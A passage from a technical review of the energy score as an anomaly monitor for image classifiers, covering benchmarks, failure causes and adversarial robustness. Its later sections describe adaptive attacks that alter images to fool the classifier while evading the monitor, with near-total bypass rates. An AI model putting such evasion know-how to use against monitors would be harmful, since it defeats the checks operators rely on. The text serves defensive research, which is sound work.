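| Places | 90.0 | 98.9 | 96.5 |
| Textures | 94.6 | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| Tissue, NCT-CRC | 29.9 | 43.6 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, CRC-VAL | 34.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| Tissue, GCHTID | 40.5 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

On photographs, energy was the best of nine detectors, or tied for best, every time. A team relying on those results would have chosen energy, but on NCT-CRC it would have rated unfamiliar tissue as more normal than familiar tissue. Energy still beat softmax confidence on all seven sets, though that advantage is of little use where both score below 50%.

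A detector's rank depends on the classifier it was tested with. *In or Out?* concludes that most detectors cannot be relied on with an arbitrary classifier, because many combinations fail even very simple tests. Results can also differ between networks with the same name. ReAct improved on plain energy by almost three points with Gursoy and Mansard's ResNet-50, but with Rozumnyi and colleagues' ResNet-50 it lowered the AUROC from 71.5% to 54.5%. The two tests also used different outliers, so the network may not be the only cause.

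A small labelled sample from the new setting can be more informative than a published rank. Wisell and Sekeh measure each detector's AUROC on such a sample, weight the detector by 2 × AUROC − 1, and drop it if its AUROC is below 50%. On NCT-CRC, this raised the AUROC of the nine-detector combination from 68.6% to 78.7%, close to the best single detector's 79.9%.

The full system also uses language models to choose which detectors to run on each image. Choosing at random with the same weights worked as well (76.6%, against 76.3% with the language models), so the gain came from the labelled sample. With 50 to 250 labelled images, AUROC ranged from 72.0% to 78.1% and did not improve steadily as the sample grew. The sample must include outliers, and it can only rule out detectors that fail on the kinds of outlier it contains.

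## Why does the score fail when nobody is attacking?

The energy score is computed only from the logits, and a classifier is trained to produce logits that separate its own classes. Two inputs with the same logits get the same energy, however different they look. This explains several of the score's failures on ordinary inputs.

### Differences that don't reach the logits

The last layer of a typical classifier is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of features. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a layer has blind spots, which are directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. A layer that maps 512 features to ten logits, one per class, has at least 502 independent directions of this kind.

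The energy score cannot separate inputs that have different features but the same logits. Suppose a model has three features a, b and c, and two classes with logits a + b and c. Inputs with features (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1) both produce the logits 4 and 1, so both have an energy of −4.05. Every score that uses only the logits, including softmax confidence, has this limit. Detectors that use the features directly, such as KNN and ViM, can still separate the two inputs.

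Other directions change the logits, but only slightly. The least singular value of the weight matrix measures the smallest such effect. Isaac-Medina and colleagues try to raise it with a penalty during training. They also add a linear layer before the last layer to reduce the number of features, which leaves fewer directions that have no effect on the logits. They test both changes on VOS and Dream-OOD, two methods that train the energy score with artificial outliers. The table gives the percentage of outliers missed when the monitor accepts 95% of normal images.

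| Normal data and base method | No change | Penalty only | Fewer features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VOS | 33.30 | 29.16 | 29.89 | 25.48 |
| CIFAR-100, VOS | 72.44 | 67.71 | 72.56 | 63.51 |
| ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD | 39.98 | 65.90 | 35.60 | 35.93 |

The combination helped every time, but the results don't fit the explanation well. Cutting the CIFAR-10 network from 128 features to ten should leave the last layer with no blind directions, yet the share of missed outliers rose to 37.18%. The extra layer is also linear, so the two layers together still turn the original 128 features into ten logits, and at least 118 directions in those features still have no effect. The gains probably come from how the changes affect training. The reported gains are also somewhat optimistic, because Isaac-Medina and colleagues used one random seed and reported the best of several penalty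 strengths for the CIFAR classifiers.

A network can also lose useful information before the last layer. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Compared with using the logits, choosing the best layer with knowledge of the outliers raised the AUROC from 87.58% to 90.25% for near outliers and from 91.21% to 96.00% for far ones. Some layers gave outliers the lower energy, so Guglielmo and Masana reversed the ranking for those layers. An operator doesn't know in advance which layer to use or whether to reverse its ranking. The best of the paper's three practical ways to combine the layers reached only 85.09% for near outliers and 88.98% for far ones, worse than using the logits.

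### Inputs far from the training data

An input can be extremely unlike the training data and still get a very low energy. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a result of this kind for softmax confidence. It covers networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, every logit has the form

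f_k(αx) = α × slope_k + constant_k

The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others, so its softmax probability approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting input, under a very mild condition on the weights.

As α grows, a classifier's energy falls without limit only if the largest slope among its logits is positive. Suppose the two logits are 2α and α. At α = 10 they are 20 and 10, and the energy is about −20, so the monitor fails and accepts the input. If the logits are −α and −2α instead, they are −10 and −20 at α = 10, and the energy is about +10, so the monitor raises an alarm. The classifier's confidence is 0.99995 in both cases.

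In practice, the largest slope is usually positive, at least in networks like those that Dietterich and Guyer examined. In those networks, the last-layer weights sum to almost zero across the classes, so the slopes do too. The largest slope must then be positive unless all the slopes are nearly equal.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A faulty sensor whose readings have no upper limit comes closer to its assumptions. But strange images within the normal range also cause problems. *In or Out?* tests detectors on simple synthetic images, some of which imitate a camera failure. A surprising number of detectors did poorly on them, particularly methods that did well on photographs.

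As a remedy, Hein and colleagues fill half of each training batch with noise images, alter each one to make the classifier as confident as possible, and train it to be unconfident on the result. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and reduced it on unrelated pictures too. However, it doesn't necessarily fix the energy score, since the logits (9, 9, 9) give a confidence of only one third but an energy of −10.1. Energy fine-tuning on the same noise images would address the energy directly.

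### Rare classes and uneven classes

Normal inputs from a rare class can look anomalous, and would even if energy tracked the density of inputs exactly. Suppose one class is a hundred times rarer than another, and typical images of the two have the same density within their own classes. The image from the rarer class then has a log density lower by log 100, or about 4.6, and an energy higher by the same amount. This difference is larger than the gap of about four between the CIFAR-10 picture and the house number.

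*Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that plain energy performed worse for classifiers trained on imbalanced data. Its AUROC was 91.55% for a classifier trained on the usual CIFAR-10 and 80.33% for one trained on a version in which the most common class has a hundred times as many images as the rarest. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 79.78% to 64.08%. Imbalance may not explain all of the difference, because the imbalanced datasets are also much smaller.

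The method itself corrects a different imbalance, the one among the outliers used for energy fine-tuning. Suppose a classifier labels 40% of those outliers as birds and only 2% as ships. Ordinary fine-tuning treats all of them alike. The balanced version gives each outlier a number Z, which in its simplest form is the average of these shares, weighted by the classifier's probabilities for that outlier. The penalty becomes

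Z × [max(0, m_out + αZ − E(x))]²

The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would lower the energy of outliers. With m_out = −5 and α = 10, an outlier that the classifier confidently calls a bird has Z = 0.4 and must reach an energy of −1. One that it confidently calls a ship has Z = 0.02 and must reach only −4.8, and its penalty has a twentieth of the weight of the bird's.

On the uneven CIFAR-10, ordinary energy fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 80.33% to 91.92%. Balancing raised it further to 92.56%, and raised classification accuracy from 74.53% to 76.22%. Reversing the weights, so that rare labels got the larger penalty, lowered the AUROC to 90.75% and accuracy to 64.24%, which supports the idea behind the method. On the ordinary CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 96.77% to 96.83%.

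The gain was clearer in road scenes, where the monitor scores every pixel to detect unexpected objects. On one test set, average precision rose from 45.61% to 54.58%. Average precision is high when the pixels ranked most anomalous are in fact anomalies.

Classes can also have different typical energies for reasons other than rarity, so a single threshold can flag every normal input from one class. Suppose 95% of normal inputs belong to class A, with energies between −14 and −10, and 5% belong to class B, with energies between −9 and −7. A threshold of −9.5 passes the intended 95% of normal inputs but flags every input from class B.

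One remedy is to give each predicted class its own threshold, as in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Another is to standardise the largest logit using the average and spread for its class. In the road-scene comparison, standardising raised average precision from 14.59% to 22.74% on one set and from 38.64% to 66.72% on another, but lowered it from 18.98% to 17.52% on a third.

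### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no adjustment of the score can solve the underlying problem. Logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, but a monitor has to detect inputs that none of the labels fit. For example, training a classifier to separate cars from trucks need not teach it what distinguishes a dog from both. If a dog happens to have the features the classifier uses to identify trucks, the classifier will confidently label it a truck.

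Researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. The logits are computed from those features, so energy can't recover a difference that the features don't contain. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and several sets of outliers, logit-based scores, including energy, missed more than 60% of outliers on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images.

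Ambiguous normal images cause the opposite error. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier may reasonably be uncertain about the label. When Li and colleagues used only such pictures as the normal data, logit-based scores distinguished them from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Some of their examples are weaker than they seem. They report that all methods did little better than guessing on the "striped" pictures from Textures, but *In or Out?* had already found that these often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. They also count it as a failure when a language classifier accepts sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. SNLI uses the same three labels as the classifier's training data, so accepting those pairs may be correct.

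The more general claim that classifiers lack the necessary information holds for the dog example but less so for large models. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled features from normal images and outliers to see how well any detector using those features could do. For the largest model they tested, this classifier fell a little more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of near outliers. The features therefore contained most of the information needed to detect the outliers, but existing detectors failed to use it.

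The detectors failed partly because the useful features differ from one kind of outlier to another. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the directions that helped with one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same problem by training detectors on known outliers. A linear detector using the features of ImageNet classifiers averaged 98.91% AUROC on new images from an outlier set it had trained on, but 91.65% on a set it had never seen. With CIFAR-100 classifiers, the figures were 94.51% and 74.70%, and the lower figure is below the 80.84% of a simple distance-based score that used no outliers. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this harm, so the risk comes from fitting more flexible detectors.

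Adding an "unfamiliar" class to the classifier has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as unfamiliar examples. The network rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they do cups. In Shah's tests on apple leaves, an extra class worked almost perfectly, but the training outliers were far more varied than Li's and the test outliers looked nothing like leaves.

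### Harmless changes and familiar mistakes

A model can still be right on an unfamiliar input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be judged by how many of the model's errors it catches, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for catching errors.

Brightened CIFAR-10 pictures illustrate one side of the problem. Moderate brightening lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that flagged all of these pictures as unfamiliar would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier's accuracy on the pictures is the same however "out-of-distribution" is defined.

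Training a classifier to flag outliers can make this worse. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. They did not test energy fine-tuning in this way, but it carries a similar risk if its training outliers resemble the altered pictures.

Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector that rejects every outlier and accepts every normal input. In most of their tests with unfamiliar classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on normal images. It missed even more when the outliers were altered or adversarial images.

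The 7% figure depends heavily on how common outliers are. If a classifier with 93.7% accuracy receives 10,000 normal images and 10,000 images of unfamiliar objects, it makes 630 errors on the normal images and 10,000 on the others, so a perfect outlier detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 unfamiliar images, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Even a perfect outlier detector misses most errors when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

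Real detectors also flag some normal inputs, and these may include many of the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including energy, and found that they ranked differently at detecting outliers than at detecting errors. Energy may well do worse on errors than on outliers, because it can be low even when the classifier is evenly split between two answers.

Guérin and colleagues also suggest setting up the monitor without the training images that the classifier gets wrong. For a monitor that draws boxes around the features of normal images, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. They expect it to help with choosing a threshold too, but did not test this.

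### Why does energy do badly on some transformers?

In Gursoy and Mansard's tests, energy did much worse on two transformers than on two convolutional networks. The transformer design may not be the cause, because networks of different types usually also differ in how they were trained.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, using eight sets of outliers. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy achieved by the original training method, then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further. The decline was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE, which both rely on energy, and negligible for GEN.

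Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training techniques such as MixUp, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These techniques narrowed the range of the largest logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

Label smoothing, another common technique, shows how training can have this effect. The target probability for the correct class might be about 90% instead of 100%, with the rest divided among all the classes. With a thousand classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by about 9.1. Beyond that, a larger gap raises the loss, whereas in ordinary training it always lowers it, so even the most familiar images can't move much further from the unfamiliar ones. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that label smoothing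 worsened detection at every strength tested, and that more smoothing did more harm.

Vision transformers are often trained with all three techniques, so training could explain much of energy's poor performance on them. The activation function is a less likely cause. Transformers commonly use GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, but in *DAVIS* (2026), replacing ReLU with GELU changed energy's AUROC only from 94.14% to 96.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.18% to 82.85% on CIFAR-100.

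In *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), GEN again did better than energy on Swin-T with the same logits, so the logits contained useful information that the energy formula didn't capture. Clipping the largest activations with ReAct raised energy's AUROC from 78.22% to 83.29%, while ASH, which keeps the largest activations and removes the smallest, lowered it to 45.26%. On this network, a few large activations seem to give unfamiliar images low energies. Clipping them isn't a general solution, since ReAct was among the methods whose performance declined most on the more accurate versions of ResNet-50.

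## Does the score catch adversarial inputs, including those aimed at the monitor?

The failures described so far happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also search for inputs on which the monitor fails. In current tests, the energy score catches a small share of adversarial inputs that don't target the monitor, and almost none of those designed to evade it.

*Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), separates attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, which make an unfamiliar input pass as familiar or make a familiar one raise an alarm. Forced alarms can also do harm, because an operator who gets too many may switch the monitor off. The tests below all start with pictures of familiar classes and try to make the classifier mislabel them.

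### Why an attack can lower the energy

The energy formula treats all classes alike, so a large logit for the wrong class lowers the energy as much as an equally large logit for the right one. Suppose a picture produces the logits (6, 5, 0) and an attacker alters it to produce (4, 12, 0). The prediction switches to the second class, and the energy falls from about −6.3 to −12.0. A monitor that flags energies above −8 would flag the original picture and accept the altered one. Softmax confidence would do no better, because it rises from 73% to 99.97%.

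Many attacks raise the same loss that training lowers, so the earlier calculation of how a training step changes the energy applies in reverse. With two classes, the energy rises while the correct label has more than half of the probability and falls afterwards. For example, a picture's logits might go from (10, 2) through (6, 6) and (2, 10) to (−2, 14). Its energy would rise from −10.0 to −6.7, then fall back to −10.0 and on to −14.0.

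An attack that stops as soon as the label changes therefore leaves the energy near its peak, where a monitor has some chance of catching it. An attack that continues past that point can lower the energy below its starting value. This calculation assumes the logits can move freely, but a real attacker can change pixels only within a limit, so the wrong logit may never get as high as the correct one was. If the logits end at (4, 8), the energy has risen from −10.0 to about −8.0.

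### Attacks that ignore the monitor

Gursoy and Mansard altered ImageNet pictures with ten standard attacks on the classifier and measured how well each detector separated the altered pictures from unaltered ones. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors. The table gives the AUROC of plain energy, in percent, for six of the attacks and the average over all ten.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
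|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 73.49 | 73.26 | 64.17 | 62.79 |
| BIM (many small steps) | 44.33 | 72.28 | 60.07 | 60.86 |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change that works) | 60.95 | 66.17 | 51.62 | 55.15 |
| C&W (also seeks a small change) | 59.55 | 66.25 | 51.74 | 55.33 |
| Square (only queries the classifier) | 62.33 | 70.84 | 64.62 | 60.27 |
| AutoAttack (a combination of attacks) | 49.83 | 71.82 | 59.70 | 58.76 |
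| Average of all ten | 54.60 | 70.29 | 59.57 | 59.40 |

The ResNet-50 results fit the calculation above. The single-step attack raised the energy enough for a moderate AUROC, and the attacks that seek a small change had the next highest AUROCs. BIM took the AUROC below 50%, so its images tended to score as more familiar than unaltered ones. This pattern didn't hold on the other three networks, where BIM was easier to detect than DeepFool and no attack took the AUROC below 50%. Perhaps the wrong logit stayed below the correct logit's original value on those networks, but the AUROCs alone can't confirm this.

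The results look worse at a fixed threshold. Gursoy and Mansard used a version of energy that first subtracts each class's average logit. Its AUROC is within half a point of plain energy's on average. They pooled the attacks and set the threshold to flag 5% of normal pictures. The score caught 7.4% of attacked pictures on ResNet-50, 16.9% on RegNet, 6.8% on ViT-B/16 and 7.8% on Swin-T, compared with the 5% that random alarms at the same rate would have caught.

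Other detectors also did poorly. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten attacks. The PRO detector adjusts each input to lower its anomaly score, then uses the new score.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.64 | 61.40 | 58.43 | 59.99 | 59.87 |
| Energy | 54.60 | 70.29 | 59.57 | 59.40 | 60.97 |
| GEN | 55.50 | 70.16 | 61.99 | 65.43 | 63.27 |
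| KNN | 57.96 | 58.88 | 54.96 | 59.24 | 57.76 |
| ViM | 56.57 | 59.83 | 55.24 | 63.47 | 58.78 |
| CADRef | 58.70 | 58.92 | 56.81 | 62.64 | 59.27 |
| PRO | 60.39 | 71.09 | 59.44 | 63.21 | 63.53 |
| TriScore | 62.11 | 72.04 | 63.11 | 65.91 | 65.79 |

By this mean, energy ranks third of the 15 existing detectors, compared with tenth for unfamiliar pictures. Its high rank is due to its results on RegNet, and on ResNet-50 it ranks twelfth. The detectors based on internal features, which did well on unfamiliar pictures, lost most of their advantage. An attacked picture still shows a familiar object, so it may differ less from the training data than a picture of a new kind of object does.

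TriScore combines the adjusted energy with two other signals. One estimates the smallest change in the network's features that would close the gap between the top logit and the logits closest to it. The other measures how much the class probabilities change when the detector flips or crops the picture. TriScore uses normal pictures to put the signals on a common scale, and gives more weight to any signal above its usual range.

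The signals fail on different attacks. Against BIM on ResNet-50, the flip-and-crop signal had an AUROC of about 70%, while energy had 44%. But the gain doesn't depend on these particular signals, since a combination of GEN, KNN and softmax confidence had a slightly higher mean than TriScore, 66.8% against 65.8%. At the threshold that flags 5% of normal pictures, TriScore never beat the best of its three signals, and on RegNet it caught 10.5% of attacked pictures while energy alone caught 16.9%.

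### A model trained as an energy model

Elflein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that was also trained to make its energy an estimate of the data's density. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, with unaltered pictures as the positive class. If there are as many unaltered pictures as attacked ones, guessing gives 50% and a completely reversed ranking gives about 31%. The column headings show how much the attacker could change each picture.

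| Attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, limit on each pixel | 95.37 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| One step, limit on the total change | 64.29 | 69.33 | 70.31 |
| Many steps, limit on each pixel | 33.82 | 34.64 | 34.59 |
| Many steps, limit on the total change | 65.30 | 70.76 | 51.61 |

The model detected the single-step attack almost perfectly when the limit applied to each pixel. Under the same limit, the many-step attack almost completely reversed the ranking, and the estimated density of the attacked pictures rose as the limit grew. Training the energy as a density didn't prevent the problem seen with ResNet-50.

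Elflein concludes that the model gives a useful signal in every case except the many-step attack with a limit on how much each pixel can change. The last case in the table is also an exception, since 51.61% is barely better than guessing.

If the limits in this test refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, even the smallest lets each pixel change by up to 30% of the brightness range, compared with 1.6% in most of Gursoy and Mansard's tests. The near-perfect detection of the single-step attack may therefore be weak evidence that the score would catch attacks a person would not notice.

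### Could a monitor flag unusually low energy?

A monitor could catch attacks that push the energy below its normal range by flagging energies that are too low as well as too high. If normal energies lie between −14 and −8, for example, it would flag a picture at −20 as well as one at −5. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, can make pictures more probable under the model than natural ones. The effect grew with the strength of the attack, which made the attacked pictures easy to detect.

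Beadini and Masi also devised an attack that fools the classifier while keeping the energy close to that of natural images, so it is neither low enough nor high enough to trigger a warning. In their slides for *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, they add that the detector may also have trouble with AutoAttack and with targeted attacks, in which the attacker aims for a particular wrong label.

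Flagging both ends of the score range makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar inputs, even when nobody attacks. To keep the same rate of false alarms, the operator has to divide it between the two ends, which raises the upper threshold.

### Attacks aimed at the monitor

Before the energy score existed, security researchers knew that detectors can fail once an attacker takes them into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes attacks that bypass ten detection methods.

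In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested energy against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector, including the detector's alarm rule. The attacker tries to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label without triggering an alarm. They used ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten categories), and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

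Each evaluation used 1,000 successful attacks on pictures that the classifier originally labelled correctly, and no pixel changed by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. The attacker targeted each detector separately. The table gives AUROCs and bypass rates in percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, bypass | SVHN, AUROC | SVHN, bypass | STL-10, AUROC | STL-10, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
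| Energy | 1.92 | 99.27 | 7.00 | 97.00 | 1.16 | 99.93 |
| Softmax confidence | 2.72 | 99.37 | 9.10 | 97.17 | 1.63 | 99.90 |
| Mahalanobis (simplified) | 0.55 | 100.00 | 16.17 | 96.97 | 11.83 | 99.70 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 3.03 | 98.00 | 8.26 | 98.60 | 36.96 | 100.00 |
| Trained verifier | 79.10 | 57.23 | 80.80 | 56.90 | 79.86 | 51.30 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked picture had a more normal energy score than the unaltered one in about 98% of random pairs. A threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered pictures flagged only 0.60% of attacked ones.

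Reversing the ranking would turn the AUROC of 1.92% into 98.08%, but only for these pictures. The attacker lowered the energy so far because the monitor didn't penalise low values. If the monitor did penalise them, the attacker could aim for an ordinary energy, as Beadini and Masi's attack does.

Energy is easy to attack partly because the same change can both fool the classifier and evade the monitor. In the example with the logits (4, 12, 0), raising one wrong logit changes the label and lowers the energy. The other existing detectors, including the two that use internal activations, failed almost as completely, so switching to one of them would not solve the problem.

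### The trained verifier

The last row of the table is Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. They train the verifier to give the original label for unaltered pictures and for pictures altered to attack both networks. In use, the classifier chooses a label and the verifier computes the probability of that label. The monitor raises an alarm if this probability is below a threshold set separately for each class.

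Nearly all of the benefit comes from training on attacked images. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, removing that training lowered the AUROC from 81.66% to 0.98% and raised the bypass rate from 53.80% to 99.80%. A second network without this training is therefore no better than the energy score.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also use "activation signatures", patterns of internal activity typical of each class, to choose harder training examples. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on unaltered pictures but reduced detection. The bypass rate on CIFAR-10 was 57.23% for the full method and 51.07% without the signatures.

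A bypass rate of 51% to 57% is a large improvement on 97% or more, but an attacker who keeps trying would probably still get through. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, three attempts would all fail only about 8% of the time. The verifier would therefore be more useful in a system that locks out a user after the first alarm than in one that only rejects the picture.

Two other attacks with the same limit on each pixel gave almost the same bypass rates. An attack that limits the total change to the picture did much better against the verifier, which had not trained on that kind of attack. Its bypass rate was 95.63% on CIFAR-10 and 94.53% on SVHN, but only 37.60% on STL-10.

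The size of the pictures may explain part of this difference. This attack allows a total change of 3.0, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in a picture. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture has 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 8/255 gives a total of about 1.7, so this attack allowed a larger total change than the others. An STL-10 picture at its usual size has 27,648 numbers, and the same change to each gives a total of about 5.2, so there this attack allowed a smaller total change. The results don't separate the effect of a larger change from that of an unfamiliar kind of attack.

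At a threshold with 5% false alarms, the verifier caught only 2.73% of pictures altered by this attack on CIFAR-10 and 2.37% on SVHN, although its AUROCs of 64.54% and 71.51% suggest a weak but usable detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed the attacks on their own verifier, and a stronger attack might get past it more often, so their figures are closer to a minimum. This matters little for the energy score, because its bypass rates are already close to 100%.

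### An adaptive attack on TriScore

Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore in a similar way on the larger ImageNet classifiers. The attacker knows the whole detector, including the values set during calibration, and can change each pixel by at most 4/255. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label and TriScore, set to flag 5% of normal pictures, raises no alarm. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on about 2,000 pictures per network, for different balances between causing a wrong label and avoiding an alarm.

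| Attacker's priority | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier only | 77.0 | 44.7 | 33.2 | 16.3 |
| Best balance found for each network | 96.0 | 97.2 | 86.5 | 99.3 |
| Strongest emphasis on evading TriScore | 24.2 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 21.6 |

On Swin-T, the attack that ignored TriScore succeeded one time in six, while the best adaptive attack almost always succeeded. A developer who ran only the first test would have judged this network the safest of the four, when it was the most exposed. An attack that puts too much weight on evasion succeeds less often, probably because it then often fails to change the label. Combining three signals makes the attacker's aims conflict somewhat, but not enough to stop the attack.

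The 16.3% attack success rate in the first row is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Across the ten standard attacks, TriScore caught only 6.8% of attacked pictures on Swin-T at the same false-alarm rate, so one would expect attacks to succeed much more often. Resistance to non-adaptive attacks seems to depend heavily on the exact attack, which is another reason not to rely on it.

Gursoy and Mansard also tested plain energy on the pictures made to evade TriScore, and at least 99% got past it. The same was true of softmax confidence, GEN and two other detectors. The attacker hadn't targeted plain energy, but one of TriScore's signals is nearly the same score, so lowering that signal would usually lower plain energy too. Of the four networks, energy had done best on RegNet against the standard attacks, with an AUROC of about 70%, but it gave no protection against these pictures.

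Both adaptive tests give the attacker complete access to the system. An attacker who can only submit pictures and see the answers has a harder task, but neither test measures how much harder. Keeping the monitor's design secret would do little to protect an energy monitor, because anyone who has the classifier's logits can compute the score. The attacker still wouldn't know the threshold, but wouldn't need to if they pushed the energy far below the normal range.

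## Can an energy-based detector be made robust to attack?

An unprotected energy monitor accepts nearly every input that an attacker designs to evade it. Researchers have made detectors harder to evade by training them on attacked images and by adding random noise before scoring. Both methods give only partial protection, and they work about as well with other scores as with energy.

### Disguised outliers and altered normal inputs

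A defence may aim to stop attackers from disguising unfamiliar inputs as normal ones, such as a picture of a mailbox altered so that a traffic-sign system accepts it and reads it as a stop sign. Another aim is to catch normal inputs, such as real stop signs, that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels them.

A detector that resists disguised outliers can still miss familiar pictures altered to fool the classifier. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) developed ALOE, a training method that protects against disguised outliers. They then altered CIFAR-10 pictures to fool the classifier, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. At a threshold that flags 5% of unaltered pictures, the ALOE-trained detector flagged only 8.85% of the altered ones. They consider this correct because the altered pictures still show familiar objects,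 but an operator who wants to catch wrong labels would count it as a failure.

### Training on attacked outliers

ALOE builds on Outlier Exposure. Before each training step, it searches for the most damaging change δ to every image, within a limit ε on each pixel. The loss is

average over normal images of max over δ [ −log p(y | x + δ) ] + λ × average over outliers of max over δ [ −(1/K) Σ log p(k | x + δ) ]

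The first part trains the network to give the correct label y to the worst version of each normal image. The second part trains it to give all K classes equal probability on the worst version of each outlier. Chen, Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and ε to 1/255.

They then attacked both the normal images and the outliers. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of Outlier Exposure fell from 98.54% to 25.13%, while ALOE's fell from 98.34% to 91.26%. The attack still raised the share of outliers ALOE missed on CIFAR-10 from 5.47% to 53.99%. On CIFAR-100, ALOE's AUROC fell from 83.72% to 61.20%. Classification accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

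The attacker had full access to the trained network and targeted its softmax confidence, which was the detection score. The test therefore covered the whole defence, but the attack took only ten steps and used the same limit as the training. Chen, Li and colleagues mentioned energy scores as earlier work but did not test them.

A limit of 1/255 is very small. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) retrained ALOE with a limit of 8/255, using a different network and different training outliers. When both groups were attacked, ALOE's AUROC was below 50% on all six outlier sets.

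Their own method, HALO, separates performance on unaltered images from stability under attack, so a developer can adjust the balance. The losses are

normal image: −log p(y | x) + β × max over δ KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + γ × helper term

outlier: KL(p(x), uniform) + β × max over δ KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the β terms penalise the largest shift that an attack can cause. The helper term doubles the change to the input and trains the network to give x + 2δ the label that an ordinary classifier gives to x + δ. Ignoring changes well beyond the limit would reduce the network's accuracy, and the helper term discourages this.

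The table gives percentages for a limit of 8/255. AUROCs are averages over several outlier sets. TRADES is an earlier method that trains on attacked normal images only.

| Training and normal data | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, normal images attacked | AUROC, outliers attacked | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 80.57 | 47.98 | 71.94 | 57.61 | 60.76 | 46.26 |
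| HALO, CIFAR-10 | 84.22 | 47.55 | 92.04 | 77.62 | 80.17 | 60.41 |
| HALO, CIFAR-100 | 60.54 | 22.78 | 77.24 | 52.02 | 52.02 | 30.05 |

TRADES and HALO classify attacked CIFAR-10 images about equally well, but HALO is much better at detection. Making the classifier robust is therefore not enough to protect the detector.

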